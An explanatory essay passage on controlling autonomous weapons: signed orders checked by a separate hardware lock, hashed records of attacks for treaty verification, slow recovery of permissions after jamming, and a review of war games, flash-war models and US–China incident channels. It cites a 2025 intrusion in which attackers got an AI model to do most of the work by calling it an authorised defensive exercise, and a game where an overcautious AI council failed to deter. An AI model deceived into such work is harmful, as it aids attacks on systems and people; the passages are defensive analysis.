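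*Humanitarian Algorithms* (Musandu, 2014) proposed a "codified key" for autonomous weapons, with fields such as the weapon's identity, the target's identity and status, and a time stamp. The weapon makes a new key whenever it senses a target, and built-in rules then allow the attack, forbid it or refer it to a human. If the key triggers conflicting rules, the weapon waits for another key. The weapon makes the key from its own sensor data, so the key doesn't prove that a commander authorised the attack.

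In FUNAG's *The Need for and Elements of a New Treaty*, Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer who supports such a treaty, lists useful limits on an attack. They include limits on the kind of target, the area, the duration, and the time between a human's legal assessment and the use of force. A commander could write most of these limits into an order that the weapon checks.

The following design is an illustration that combines these ideas with standard cryptography.

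| Part of the order | Example | Size | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon identity | Munition 4471 | 32 bits | Use of the order on another weapon |
| Permitted area | Within 10 km of a given point | 80 bits | Attacks elsewhere |
| Target class | Two listed types of military radar | 16 bits | Attacks on other kinds of object |
| Expiry time | 14:30 today | 32 bits | Attacks after the situation may have changed |
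| Counter | 18 | 32 bits | Replay of an old order |
| Signature | Made with the commander's key | 512 bits | Forgery and alteration |

The whole order is 704 bits long, so a slow radio sending 2,400 bits per second would transmit it in about 0.3 seconds. It would travel from the commander to the weapon as follows:

1. The commander chooses the area, target class and expiry time, and approves them on the screen of a signing device.
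2. The device computes the signature from the five fields and a private key that never leaves the device.
3. The order travels over any available network. An enemy can block it, but changing any field makes the signature invalid.
4. A lock in the weapon checks the signature with the matching public key. It also checks the weapon's identity, the expiry time, and that the counter is higher than the last one it accepted.
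5. If the order passes, the lock stores the new counter and the weapon may begin its search.
6. Before each shot, the lock compares the time, the weapon's position and the target's label with the order. It connects the firing circuit only if all three comply.
7. At 14:30 the lock disconnects the firing circuit until a new order arrives.

Oktenli argued in a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the permission check that unlocks a weapon should sit outside the targeting software's AI model, preferably in hardware the model doesn't control. He pointed to a 2025 cyberattack in which a state-linked group got a model to carry out most of an intrusion by telling it the work was an authorised defensive exercise. With a separate lock, an enemy who deceived the targeting software in the same way would still need a signed order to unlock the weapon.

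A signed order has two advantages over a PAL code. A leaked order unlocks only one weapon, and only until it expires. Capturing a weapon also reveals only a public key, so it doesn't endanger the rest of the fleet, as capturing a drone with a shared MAVLink key can.

### What the lock can check for itself

The lock can reliably check the weapon's identity and the counter, because it stores both. It can also enforce the expiry time if it has its own clock, since even a cheap one drifts by only a few seconds a day.

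The area is harder to enforce because the lock depends on the weapon's navigation. If an enemy sends false satellite signals, the lock may calculate that the weapon is inside the permitted area when it is over a town outside it. Inertial navigation would resist this deception, but a system that drifts by 2 km per hour could be wrong by 3 km after 90 minutes. A planner who relied on it would have to keep the boundary at least 3 km from the town.

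The lock can't check the target class. It receives a label from the recognition software, so if the software labels a civilian radar as military, the lock will permit the attack.

Choosing an expiry period also means balancing the risk of theft against the risk of jamming. If Zittrain's satellites sent a renewal every day and each renewal lasted 30 days, an army could keep using its tanks through nearly a month of jamming, but a thief could use a stolen tank for just as long. Zittrain acknowledged that a switch could fail when needed or let an enemy disable the weapons. He also worried that governments would export more weapons because they trusted the switch, making matters worse if thieves learned to bypass it.

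*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes a working interface that lets AI language models command drones and checks dangerous commands more strictly than safe ones. Before cutting a drone's motors, for example, the interface returns a warning and a short-lived token, and the sender must repeat the command with the token. Orders to land or fly home need no token, so this check doesn't delay an emergency recovery.

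The sender may itself be a language model, however, so a repeated command doesn't prove that a person read the warning. The signing device in the lock design has a similar weakness, because an officer could leave it unlocked and a program could then approve the orders.

### Sealed records of each attack

A lock controls only the weapons that have one, so a state might want to know whether its rival is secretly using weapons without one. The same armed drone can often attack under remote control or by itself, depending only on its software. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) judged it virtually impossible to verify that software has no autonomous option, and thought armed forces would find the attempt far too intrusive. Altmann (2024) added in *Verification Is Possible* that even if inspectors found no such option, the owner could quickly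 upload a different version of the software.

Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking attacks after they happen. Their treaty would ban autonomous weapons, with narrow exceptions for supervised defences against incoming projectiles. For every attack by a remotely operated weapon, an identified operator and commander would be accountable. The evidence would accumulate in these steps:

1. The operator and the commander use physical keys containing their identity codes. The weapon does not work without them.
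2. The control station records the video and other data on the operator's screen, the operator's hands on the controls, and every command. The recording starts just before the operator selects the target and ends shortly after the order to fire.
3. A "glass box" at the control station computes a hash of this record and stores it with the time of the order. The name refers to its openly published hardware and software.
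4. The control station sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon. That box separately detects the shot, records when it happened, and stores a hash of the weapon's own data.
5. An international inspectorate periodically collects the hashes and times. The state keeps the full records.
6. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the inspectorate asks for the full records of some attacks. It chooses them at random or because something looked suspicious.

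A hash function such as SHA-256, which MAVLink uses for signing, computes a short number called a hash from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, but with a full stop added to the sentence, it begins with ef537f25.

Suppose a drone attacks without an operator's order, and a month later its owner edits the record to show that an operator gave one. The inspectors compute the hash of the edited record and compare it with the hash of the original, which they already hold. The two differ, so the inspectors know that someone changed the record, though not what it originally contained.

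The owner could try to prepare two versions with the same hash before depositing the hash, then hand over whichever version was more convenient. Finding such a pair with SHA-256 would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

The recorded times provide another check, because an order must come before the shot it caused. If the weapon holds the control station's hash, the two must also have been in contact around the time of the attack. But their clocks have to agree closely. If an order takes half a second to reach a drone whose clock is two seconds slow, an unaltered record can show the shot before the order. Jamming just after the order could also prevent the hash from arriving, so a missing hash does not prove that the weapon acted alone.

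Many drones destroy themselves when they hit their target, so Altmann suggests that these weapons send their data to the control station immediately before the attack and the station compute both hashes. In Ukraine, that record would often end before impact. If a pilot locks on from 1 km away and a jammer cuts the link 300 metres from the target, the record would show which object the pilot chose but not what the drone hit.

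### False records and missing ones

A hash proves that nobody has changed a record since the glass box sealed it, but not that the record was true. A state could build a control station that issues the order automatically and feeds the glass box a fabricated video of an operator's hands. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledged that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult, and claimed only that their evidence would be hard to forge. AI-generated video has made this forgery much easier since 2013, although the forger would still have to produce the video before the record was sealed and make it match the weapon's own data.

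Random checks work well against violations that leave a record. If 1% of a state's recorded attacks lacked a genuine human order, and each false record would fail examination, checking 300 at random would expose at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Random checks can't find an attack that left no hash, for example because the owner used an unregistered drone or a firing circuit that bypassed the glass box. Altmann suggests looking for reactions too fast for a human, or for a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control. Inspectors could also use witnesses and online evidence. These methods might expose a large force of autonomous weapons, but would probably miss isolated attacks.

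A state could also keep an autonomous mode unused until a major war and then expel the inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann reply that effective autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which would be hard to hide. Their argument is weaker for small drones that can be tested indoors or in an ordinary field than for large aircraft.

In 2024, Altmann argued for a ban partly on the grounds that armed forces would not have to give up anything they depended on. He wrote that weapons able to search an area for targets did not yet exist, apart from possible early models used in Libya and Ukraine. Since then, Russia has probably fielded such a weapon, the V2U. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported in August a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that drones had been allowed to select and kill targets without human oversight in a test. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim. Recording human decisions would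 work as well as before, but states now have more to lose by agreeing to the ban.

Even without a treaty, states could use the records to build confidence. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes and confirm that a recording was authentic. A state accused of an autonomous attack could then show that a person had ordered it, without opening its software to inspection.

### Permissions that shrink quickly and return slowly

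Gubrud and Altmann's records would not stop a weapon during an attack. Oktenli's proposal concerns what a weapon may do during an attack, particularly after jamming has interrupted its link or corrupted its sensors. He published it in August 2026 in another article for the Modern War Institute.

Suppose a commander has approved limits within which a loitering munition may attack. Its link drops, its satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke obscures the target, so its software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then the link returns for a second, or the target track looks steady for a few seconds. If the software restores permission as soon as one measurement improves, the munition may attack on poor evidence. An enemy could also control when the munition can attack by switching a jammer on and off.

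Oktenli's solution is for the weapon to lose permission immediately but regain it only after sustained, corroborated recovery. Engineers call this kind of difference between switching off and switching on hysteresis. A thermostat uses it when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that the boiler does not keep starting and stopping around a single temperature. The proposal has four parts:

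1. For each action, such as navigating, tracking a target or attacking it, designers state what evidence the weapon needs.
2. If required evidence fails, the weapon loses the permission at once. To regain it, the weapon needs evidence that stays good for long enough, confirmation from an independent source, fresh approval from an operator, or some combination.
3. The restored permission applies only to the evidence that justified it. If the target track, navigation solution or software version changes before the attack, the permission lapses.
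4. Testers attack the recovery process with jamming and deception, and plot the weapon's permissions over time.

Requiring sustained evidence protects against random sensor faults, but protecting against deliberate deception also takes independent confirmation. Suppose a damaged sensor has an independent 20% chance each second of producing a reading that looks good. A weapon that accepts one good reading would regain permission after about five seconds on average. The chance that any given ten consecutive readings all look good is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. But an enemy who sends a steady false signal can keep sending it for as long as the weapon requires, so the weapon also needs a second source that the signal doesn't affect.

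Oktenli doesn't propose a single recovery time. A missile defence under heavy attack may need to recover in seconds, while a munition near civilians could wait much longer or require an operator's approval. He considers the rule compatible with Directive 3000.09, and points out that a Pentagon testing manual already calls for electronic attacks and tests of degraded conditions. His plot of permissions over time would add something specific to measure, and would specify what a weapon may do after it loses its link, which the directive leaves open.

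One objection is that enemies would put a jammer beside every valuable target. Oktenli replies that the enemy will jam in any case, and that leaving the weapon's permissions unchanged does not defeat jamming but "simply converts uncertainty into permission." He wants designers to decide beforehand what the weapon may still do while jammed. It might continue to navigate, follow a target, relay data or fly to a safe area. It might also be allowed to attack some classes of target if several independent onboard sensors agree.

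This rule makes it harder for an enemy to trigger a mistaken attack, but easier to prevent a correct one. It suits a munition near civilians, where the risk of a mistake justifies losing some attacks, but is less suited to an army that needs to destroy well-defended targets. If the weapon needs 30 seconds of clean evidence to regain permission, a jammer that transmits for one second in every 20 will keep it from ever doing so. Without the slow recovery, the same jammer would deny permission only about 5% of the time.

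Letting the weapon attack classes of target that its onboard sensors can identify reduces this drawback. But the weapon can then attack without contact with an operator, so its recognition software has to be reliable enough to replace one.

Oktenli has also tried to express the idea mathematically. His technical report, *HMAA — Hierarchical Mission Authority Architecture* (2026), calculates an authority score between 0 and 1 from operator quality, confidence in the context, environmental threat and trust in the sensors. The score determines which of five permission tiers the system is in. The sensor-trust figure multiplies the rest of the calculation, so if it falls to zero, the weapon has no authority, however good the operator is.

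The report tests the model only in simulation and leaves formal proof and hardware tests for later. A score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance that the target is correct, so someone still has to show that the tiers match real risks. *Research Platform* describes a physical test bed for the idea and refers to patent disclosures, so Oktenli may benefit if the armed forces adopt it.

### Stolen keys, cheap drones and changed software

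| Problem | Signed order | Sealed records | Shrinking permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | A thief can sign valid orders | A thief can make an attack appear to come from someone else | Matters if an operator's approval restores permission |
| Thousands of cheap weapons | Every weapon needs a lock and a valid order | A glass box at each control station is practical, but one on each drone may not be | A cheap drone may have no independent sensor to confirm recovery |
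| Secrecy | An intercepted order reveals the planned area and time unless the sender encrypts it | The times of the hashes could reveal how often a unit attacks | An enemy who learns the recovery time can adjust its jamming |
| Delay | Small before launch, but too long for approving each shot at incoming missiles | None during the attack; the check comes months later | The weapon misses opportunities while it recovers |
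| Unrecorded modes | A second firing circuit can bypass the lock | An attack may leave no hash | A hidden mode can ignore the rules |
| Changed software | It can mislabel targets, though it can't open a separate lock without an order | It can supply false data before sealing | It can change the thresholds |

Requiring several signatures makes a stolen key much less dangerous. In a threshold signature scheme, a set number of key holders must sign an order before it is valid. *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026) develops a version for devices with little computing power, such as drones. Its example is a search-and-rescue swarm whose instructions need signatures from multiple controllers.

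Suppose any three of five headquarters can sign an order, and an enemy has a 1% chance of stealing each one's key. If the thefts are independent, the chance that the enemy steals at least three keys is about 1 in 100,000. If each headquarters also has a 20% chance of being out of contact, at least three will be available 94% of the time, compared with 80% for a single headquarters. The scheme therefore does better than a single key on both sides of the always/never dilemma. But collecting three signatures takes time, and an attack on software the headquarters share could compromise all five keys.

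Cheap drones would strain the people who issue orders more than the computers. If an army used 300,000 drones a month, its commanders would have to sign 10,000 orders a day or cover many drones with each order. Under pressure, they would probably sign orders that cover large areas and expire late. The lock would accept these orders, but they would restrain the weapon very little, much as a code of eight zeros did little to restrain the use of the Minuteman missile.

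The records would need little storage. One minute of two video streams at 5 megabits per second each is 75 megabytes, so records of 300,000 attacks would take up 22.5 terabytes, about as much as one large hard drive holds. Altmann calls the extra cost negligible compared with developing and maintaining remotely operated weapons. That is plausible for a Reaper, but a $50 glass box would add 14% to the price of a $350 FPV drone. Inspectors also couldn't examine hundreds of thousands of drones that armies use up within weeks, so they would have to rely on the control stations.

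Gubrud and Altmann say that a stolen database of hashes would contain only gibberish. This is true of the hashes, but the timestamps stored with them could show when a unit was busy or had stopped attacking. A state could reduce this leak by encrypting each timestamp before depositing it and releasing the key later.

Designers could guard against altered software by adding a hash of the approved version to the signed order. The lock would not connect the firing circuit if the weapon was running anything else. The lock would have to read the weapon's memory directly, because altered software could report the approved hash. This check would detect an intruder's changes, but not a hidden mode in the version the owner approved. It would also block an urgent software fix until a commander signed a new order.

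### What a valid order and a true record can prove

A lock shows who authorised the use of a weapon, and a record shows what someone ordered, but neither shows that the machine chose the right target. Suppose a commander signs an order to attack two types of military radar near a city. The munition stays within the area, finds the civilian airport's radar before the order expires and mislabels it as one of the permitted types. The signature is valid, and the record of the order is complete and unaltered. Oktenli's rule would prevent the attack only if something made the evidence look doubtful, and the software may assign high confidence to the wrong label.

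A signature authorising an attack shows that someone used a particular key, but not that the officer who owns it was present, understood the order or acted freely. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that existing protocols for AI agents in general can show that a system had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible or whether anyone validly granted the authority.

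The three designs might have had different effects on the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. A lock would have let both crews fire, because they were authorised users. In the Tornado's case, a record of the misleading symbol on the screen and the Patriot crew's decision to fire would have helped the inquiry, but it would not have saved the aircrew. Oktenli's rule might have saved the Tornado if the designers had made automatic or rapid fire depend on a link to headquarters, because this battery had no data link. But the same rule could have left the battery defenceless against a real missile.

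The records Gubrud and Altmann propose are most useful when a human picks the target. Reviewers can see the same video as the operator, measure how long the operator had, and judge whether that was long enough to tell a soldier from a civilian. If an operator approved a hundred targets in a row after two seconds each, the signatures would all be valid, but reviewers could see from the records how little control the operator had exercised. For a weapon that picks its own targets, a record of the sensor images and labels could help engineers find the cause of a mistake and correct the software before the next attack.

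## The RAND war game and deterrence with automated forces

If an automated weapon attacks by mistake during a standoff between two armed countries, the other side may retaliate before engineers can study the record of the attack and correct the software. Each country therefore has to consider how its opponent's software will behave as well as its own. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, used a war game to explore how automation might affect deterrence in a conventional conflict.

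### The course of the game

The game took place in a future East Asia where China, the United States and American allies, including Japan and South Korea, had large numbers of autonomous systems. China left many battlefield decisions to AI, including a central decision-support system called Laoshi, but many of its ships and submarines still had crews. On the American and Japanese side, people made most of the decisions and much of the equipment had no crew. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research foundation, describes these events:

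1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, but this had little effect because the carrier was not very modern.
2. Japan and the United States held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy. China only watched.
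3. Following its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed cargo ship sank.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. They then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
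6. China fired missiles at both fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

Researchers distinguish accidental escalation, which begins with something nobody intended, such as a malfunction, from inadvertent escalation, in which a side acts deliberately but doesn't expect the reaction. RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The Sasakawa account points more to misunderstandings that could have happened at human speed. The Americans did not know what the lone destroyer meant, and China may have thought that attacking machines carried little risk.

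RAND also reports that players changed the autonomy settings of their weapons to signal resolve. An opponent can't see these settings, so a government has to announce them and hope to be believed. In the game, Japan and the United States tried this around the Senkakus, but China still started a blockade soon afterwards.

### How little one game can prove

RAND concluded that escalation is least likely, and mistakes do the least harm, when people make the decisions and machines are exposed to attack. People can then stop to think, and losing a machine creates less pressure for revenge than losing a crew. The most dangerous combination is the reverse, as on the Chinese side, where machines made the decisions and crews were exposed. But the safer arrangement also left Japan and the United States reacting to China's moves.

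This reasoning is plausible, but the game is weak evidence for it. China was also the side trying to change the status quo, so it might have held the initiative whatever equipment it had. The game's software was imaginary and could behave only as the designers, players or rules dictated. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation cautions that war game results depend on the participants.

A single game could end in open fighting by chance even if only 5% of such games did. To show that automation raised the chance of fighting from 20% to 50%, researchers would need about 40 games with it and 40 without, by the usual statistical standards. They would also have to keep everything else about the crisis the same.

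Two other games did vary the human role. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes a commercial board game adapted to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. The game concerned how well small units fight, so it provides little evidence about whether an opponent would be deterred.

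The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a more relevant game about Taiwan, in which China faced an American national security council led by humans and another led by AI. The human council decided not to defend Kinmen and Matsu, small islands that Taiwan holds near the Chinese coast. But it sent escorts through China's blockade and warned that it considered an attack on an American satellite an act of war. The AI council was more cautious. China backed down against the human council but invaded Taiwan when it faced the AI council.

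The result suggests that an overly cautious AI can be dangerous, as can one that escalates too readily, because it may fail to deter. But this is a single comparison, and other software might behave quite differently. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models run simulated countries and found that all of them sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Those models are now several generations old.

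*Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) describes a more recent game that tested autonomous submarines as a way to deter or counter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The submarines showed promise for surveillance before a war and for swarming attacks in narrow passages, but were vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait. Garlauskas judged that they would be useful in large numbers but not decisive. The game did not test how much control people should keep over them.

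### Why automated forces might deter

The first argument for automated deterrence is that automated weapons can keep fighting after their links are cut. If an attacker expects a 70% chance of cutting off a force of remotely controlled drones, it expects at most a 30% chance that they will respond. Drones that need no link can respond whenever they survive, so jamming links or destroying a headquarters becomes less attractive as an opening move. The Soviet Perimeter system provided a similar assurance for nuclear forces. Crewed ships also have this advantage because the people on board can fight without a link, so automation adds it mainly to weapons that would otherwise need a remote pilot.

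The other argument is that an opponent is less likely to dismiss a threat as a bluff if the response is fixed in advance. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat is more credible if the person making it can't back out. A president who threatens to sink any ship that crosses a line might hesitate when one does. If the president has handed the decision to machines and can't take it back, the opponent has no reason to hope for hesitation.

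A commitment to respond automatically deters an opponent only if the opponent believes that the response is fixed. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* points out that a deterrent threat depends on how the opponent perceives and understands it. Software is poor proof of a commitment because its owner can change it secretly and has a reason to exaggerate how strict it is, so a government can still bluff. It could demonstrate the weapons in public, but this might teach the opponent how to avoid triggering them, or how to trigger them on purpose.

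Schelling also described threats that leave something to chance. Two rivals in a crisis may both take steps that raise the risk of a war neither wants, and the one that tolerates more risk gets its way. Automated forces could create this kind of risk without anyone deciding to attack, but they could also start the war that both sides want to avoid.

### Why losing machines signals little resolve

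In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling explained why a small American garrison helped protect West Berlin. The garrison could not defeat the Soviet army, but its soldiers would die in an attack, and the United States could hardly ignore their deaths. Losing a few drones would not create the same pressure to respond.

In two real incidents, the absence of a crew probably helped to keep the peace, though it may also have made the drones more tempting targets. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike ten minutes before it was due, because killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. In 2023 a Russian pilot harassed an American MQ-9 drone and caused it to crash in the Black Sea, and the United States did not retaliate with force.

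RAND concluded from its game that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. It also found that other countries may not see replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones as a sign of weaker commitment. The two findings are compatible if opponents also consider what a country would do after losing its uncrewed systems, but a single game isn't enough to establish how they would judge that.

### When two automated forces meet

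In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Michael Horowitz, who later became a Pentagon official, examined how autonomous weapons could make crises less stable through their speed and the loss of human control over decisions in battle. Opponents also can't see how the weapons are programmed. If each side fears that the other's weapons will react faster than people can, each has a reason to attack first.

Jürgen Altmann, who helped design the sealed records described earlier, and the political scientist Frank Sauer explored this danger in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They considered two swarms close enough to attack each other within seconds. One swarm could fire because of a malfunction, or because a sensor mistook sunlight for a rocket flame. The other would respond, and both could keep escalating before anyone intervened. Sunlight also caused the Soviet false alarm of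 1983, but Stanislav Petrov had time to doubt the warning.

A simple model shows why neither side can rule this out by checking its own software. Suppose each force answers every shot with a certain average number of its own. An exchange dies out only if

side A's shots per shot received × side B's shots per shot received < 1

If A answers each incoming shot with an average of 1.2 shots and B with 0.7, the product is 0.84 and the firing dies out. If B then installs an update that raises its rate to 0.9, the product becomes 1.08 and the firing grows. B's software still looks restrained, because it fires fewer shots than it receives. If both sides answered each shot with 1.5 shots, and each response took two seconds, the tenth response would contain about 58 shots and come 20 seconds after the first shot.

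Financial markets had a similar problem on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another, and then largely recovered. A five-second automatic pause in trading on one exchange helped to stop the fall, but no comparable institution can impose a pause on two hostile armies.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarises the literature on "flash wars" and argues that it neglects how AI could help rivals bargain. The model also leaves out two limits on a real exchange. Conventional weapons run out, so the firing may end when the forces in contact have destroyed each other. Designers can also let a weapon shoot down incoming missiles but not attack whoever launched them, which prevents much of the feedback.

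A flash war that consumed two whole armed forces therefore seems unlikely. A more realistic danger is that leaders who have just learned they lost several ships must decide what to do without knowing whether the other side meant to attack. They might then order further escalation themselves. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, particularly signals of de-escalation. For example, a captain might see that an enemy ship is turning away to end a fight, while software that tracks only the ship's range and weapons might keep firing.

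### Threats to nuclear forces

Automated conventional weapons could also make nuclear war more likely. In the FUNAG volume, Moa Peldán Carlsson and Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute explain that better sensors, and vehicles that can search the deep sea by themselves, could make it harder for a country to hide and protect the nuclear weapons it relies on for retaliation.

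A country that feared losing its nuclear weapons this way might threaten to use them in response to a conventional attack, keep them at higher readiness, build more, or automate part of its nuclear command. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin stress that a government may react this way even if its opponent doesn't have the abilities it fears. They acknowledge that the same technology could improve early warning and make a country feel safer.

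In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled 117 cheap drones into Russia in trucks and used them to attack nuclear-capable bombers at several air bases. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so such an attack does not necessarily lead to nuclear war. But Russia still had its missile submarines and silos, and might have reacted differently to an attack that threatened those as well.

Nuclear deterrence is only a partial guide to deterrence with automated conventional forces, because the weapons differ in several ways.

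| | Nuclear weapons | Automated conventional weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | About 12,000 warheads worldwide | Potentially millions, judging by drone production for the war in Ukraine |
| Destructiveness | One can destroy a city | One usually destroys a vehicle, a building or at most a ship |
| Visibility | Satellites can find silos and bombers, but not submarines at sea | Satellites may see ships and aircraft, but not the rules in their software |
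| Warning time | About 30 minutes for a missile between Russia and the United States, less for one from a nearby submarine | Seconds for forces already in contact, hours for a slow drone from far away |
| Correcting an error | Nobody can recall a missile in flight | An operator may recall a weapon if its link works, and leaders can stop after the first losses |

Large numbers of machines make mistakes more frequent. If opposing machines meet 1,000 times a day, and one meeting in 100,000 leads to a mistaken attack, such an attack will happen about every 100 days. That rate would be intolerable for a nuclear force, but two countries could survive mistaken attacks by small drones if their leaders recognised them as mistakes.

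Visible weapons do not guarantee that an adversary will understand a state's intentions. In a simulated war with China described in a Department of Defense (2014) document, China moved nuclear missiles out of their base to protect them, and the American side took this as a show of resolve. China later sent missile submarines to sea as a deliberate signal, but the Americans never learned of it. People made both mistakes, so keeping humans in charge does not by itself prevent signals from being misread or missed.

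Some weapons combine the problems of both columns. Another RAND paper describes Status-6, a Russian underwater drone meant to carry a nuclear weapon to the American coast, probably in retaliation for an American strike. It needs some autonomy because radio works poorly underwater. At roughly 100 km per hour, a 7,000 km journey would take 70 hours, and its owners might discover a mistake in that time but be unable to contact the drone.

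### Rules for encounters at sea and in the air

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea. It barred their navies, for example, from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other's ships. Each side could see whether the other was following the rules, so neither had to trust the other's intentions. In 2021 Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems.

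Existing rules are poorly suited to uncrewed vehicles. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, some require precautions such as a permanent lookout on board, while others cover only ships and aircraft with crews. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at the Center for a New American Security, therefore organised a war game with Stanford's Hoover Institution to test new safety rules. The game was set around 2030, in a crisis where an American carrier group supported the Philippines against China, and the United States and China both had large fleets of uncrewed vehicles. The options ranged from an American statement of good practice to extensive negotiations with China.

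The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused or broke them. Shugart argued that they would give up little by doing so, since the United States would probably program its vehicles that way anyway. Adopting the rules would also put pressure on China and remove one source of confusion. China could exploit a predictable vehicle, for example by repeatedly forcing it to turn away, but rules that allow self-defence and leave out the exact distance at which a vehicle changes course would reduce that risk.

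Rules about behaviour are also easier to check than rules about autonomy. Radar can show whether a drone kept its distance from a ship, regardless of who or what was steering it.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

A hotline lets a government explain an incident after it happens. Before President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, American and Chinese officials proposed a notification system for AI incidents. One use would be to tell the other country when an autonomous system had done something that country might mistake for an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*.

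The published agreement was less specific. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements of 25 and 26 September. The American sentence promises a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where "SI" stands for the Trump administration's term "super intelligence". The Chinese sentence is almost the same but uses "AI", and neither sentence mentions weapons.

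The experts VOA interviewed for *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly had other incidents in mind, such as an AI agent breaking into websites or accidentally shutting down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for warning each other. Warning the other country about an incident involving a secret weapon would be harder still, because a truthful warning might reveal how the weapon works.

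On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had agreed to a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

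A hotline would be far too slow to interrupt an exchange that lasts 20 seconds, but it could help leaders decide afterwards whether an attack was deliberate. It might also have helped in the RAND game, where the misunderstandings arose between moves and China could have explained the lone destroyer. But a hotline only helps if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart.

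Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In the more general Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

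If the understanding applies beyond nuclear weapons, it goes further than the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024. Its scope also depends on what "major" means. A missile attack on a fleet would surely count, but shooting down an uncrewed aircraft might not, even though that was one of the steps that led to such an attack in the RAND game. Trump and Xi could clarify the term when they meet in Miami in mid-December.
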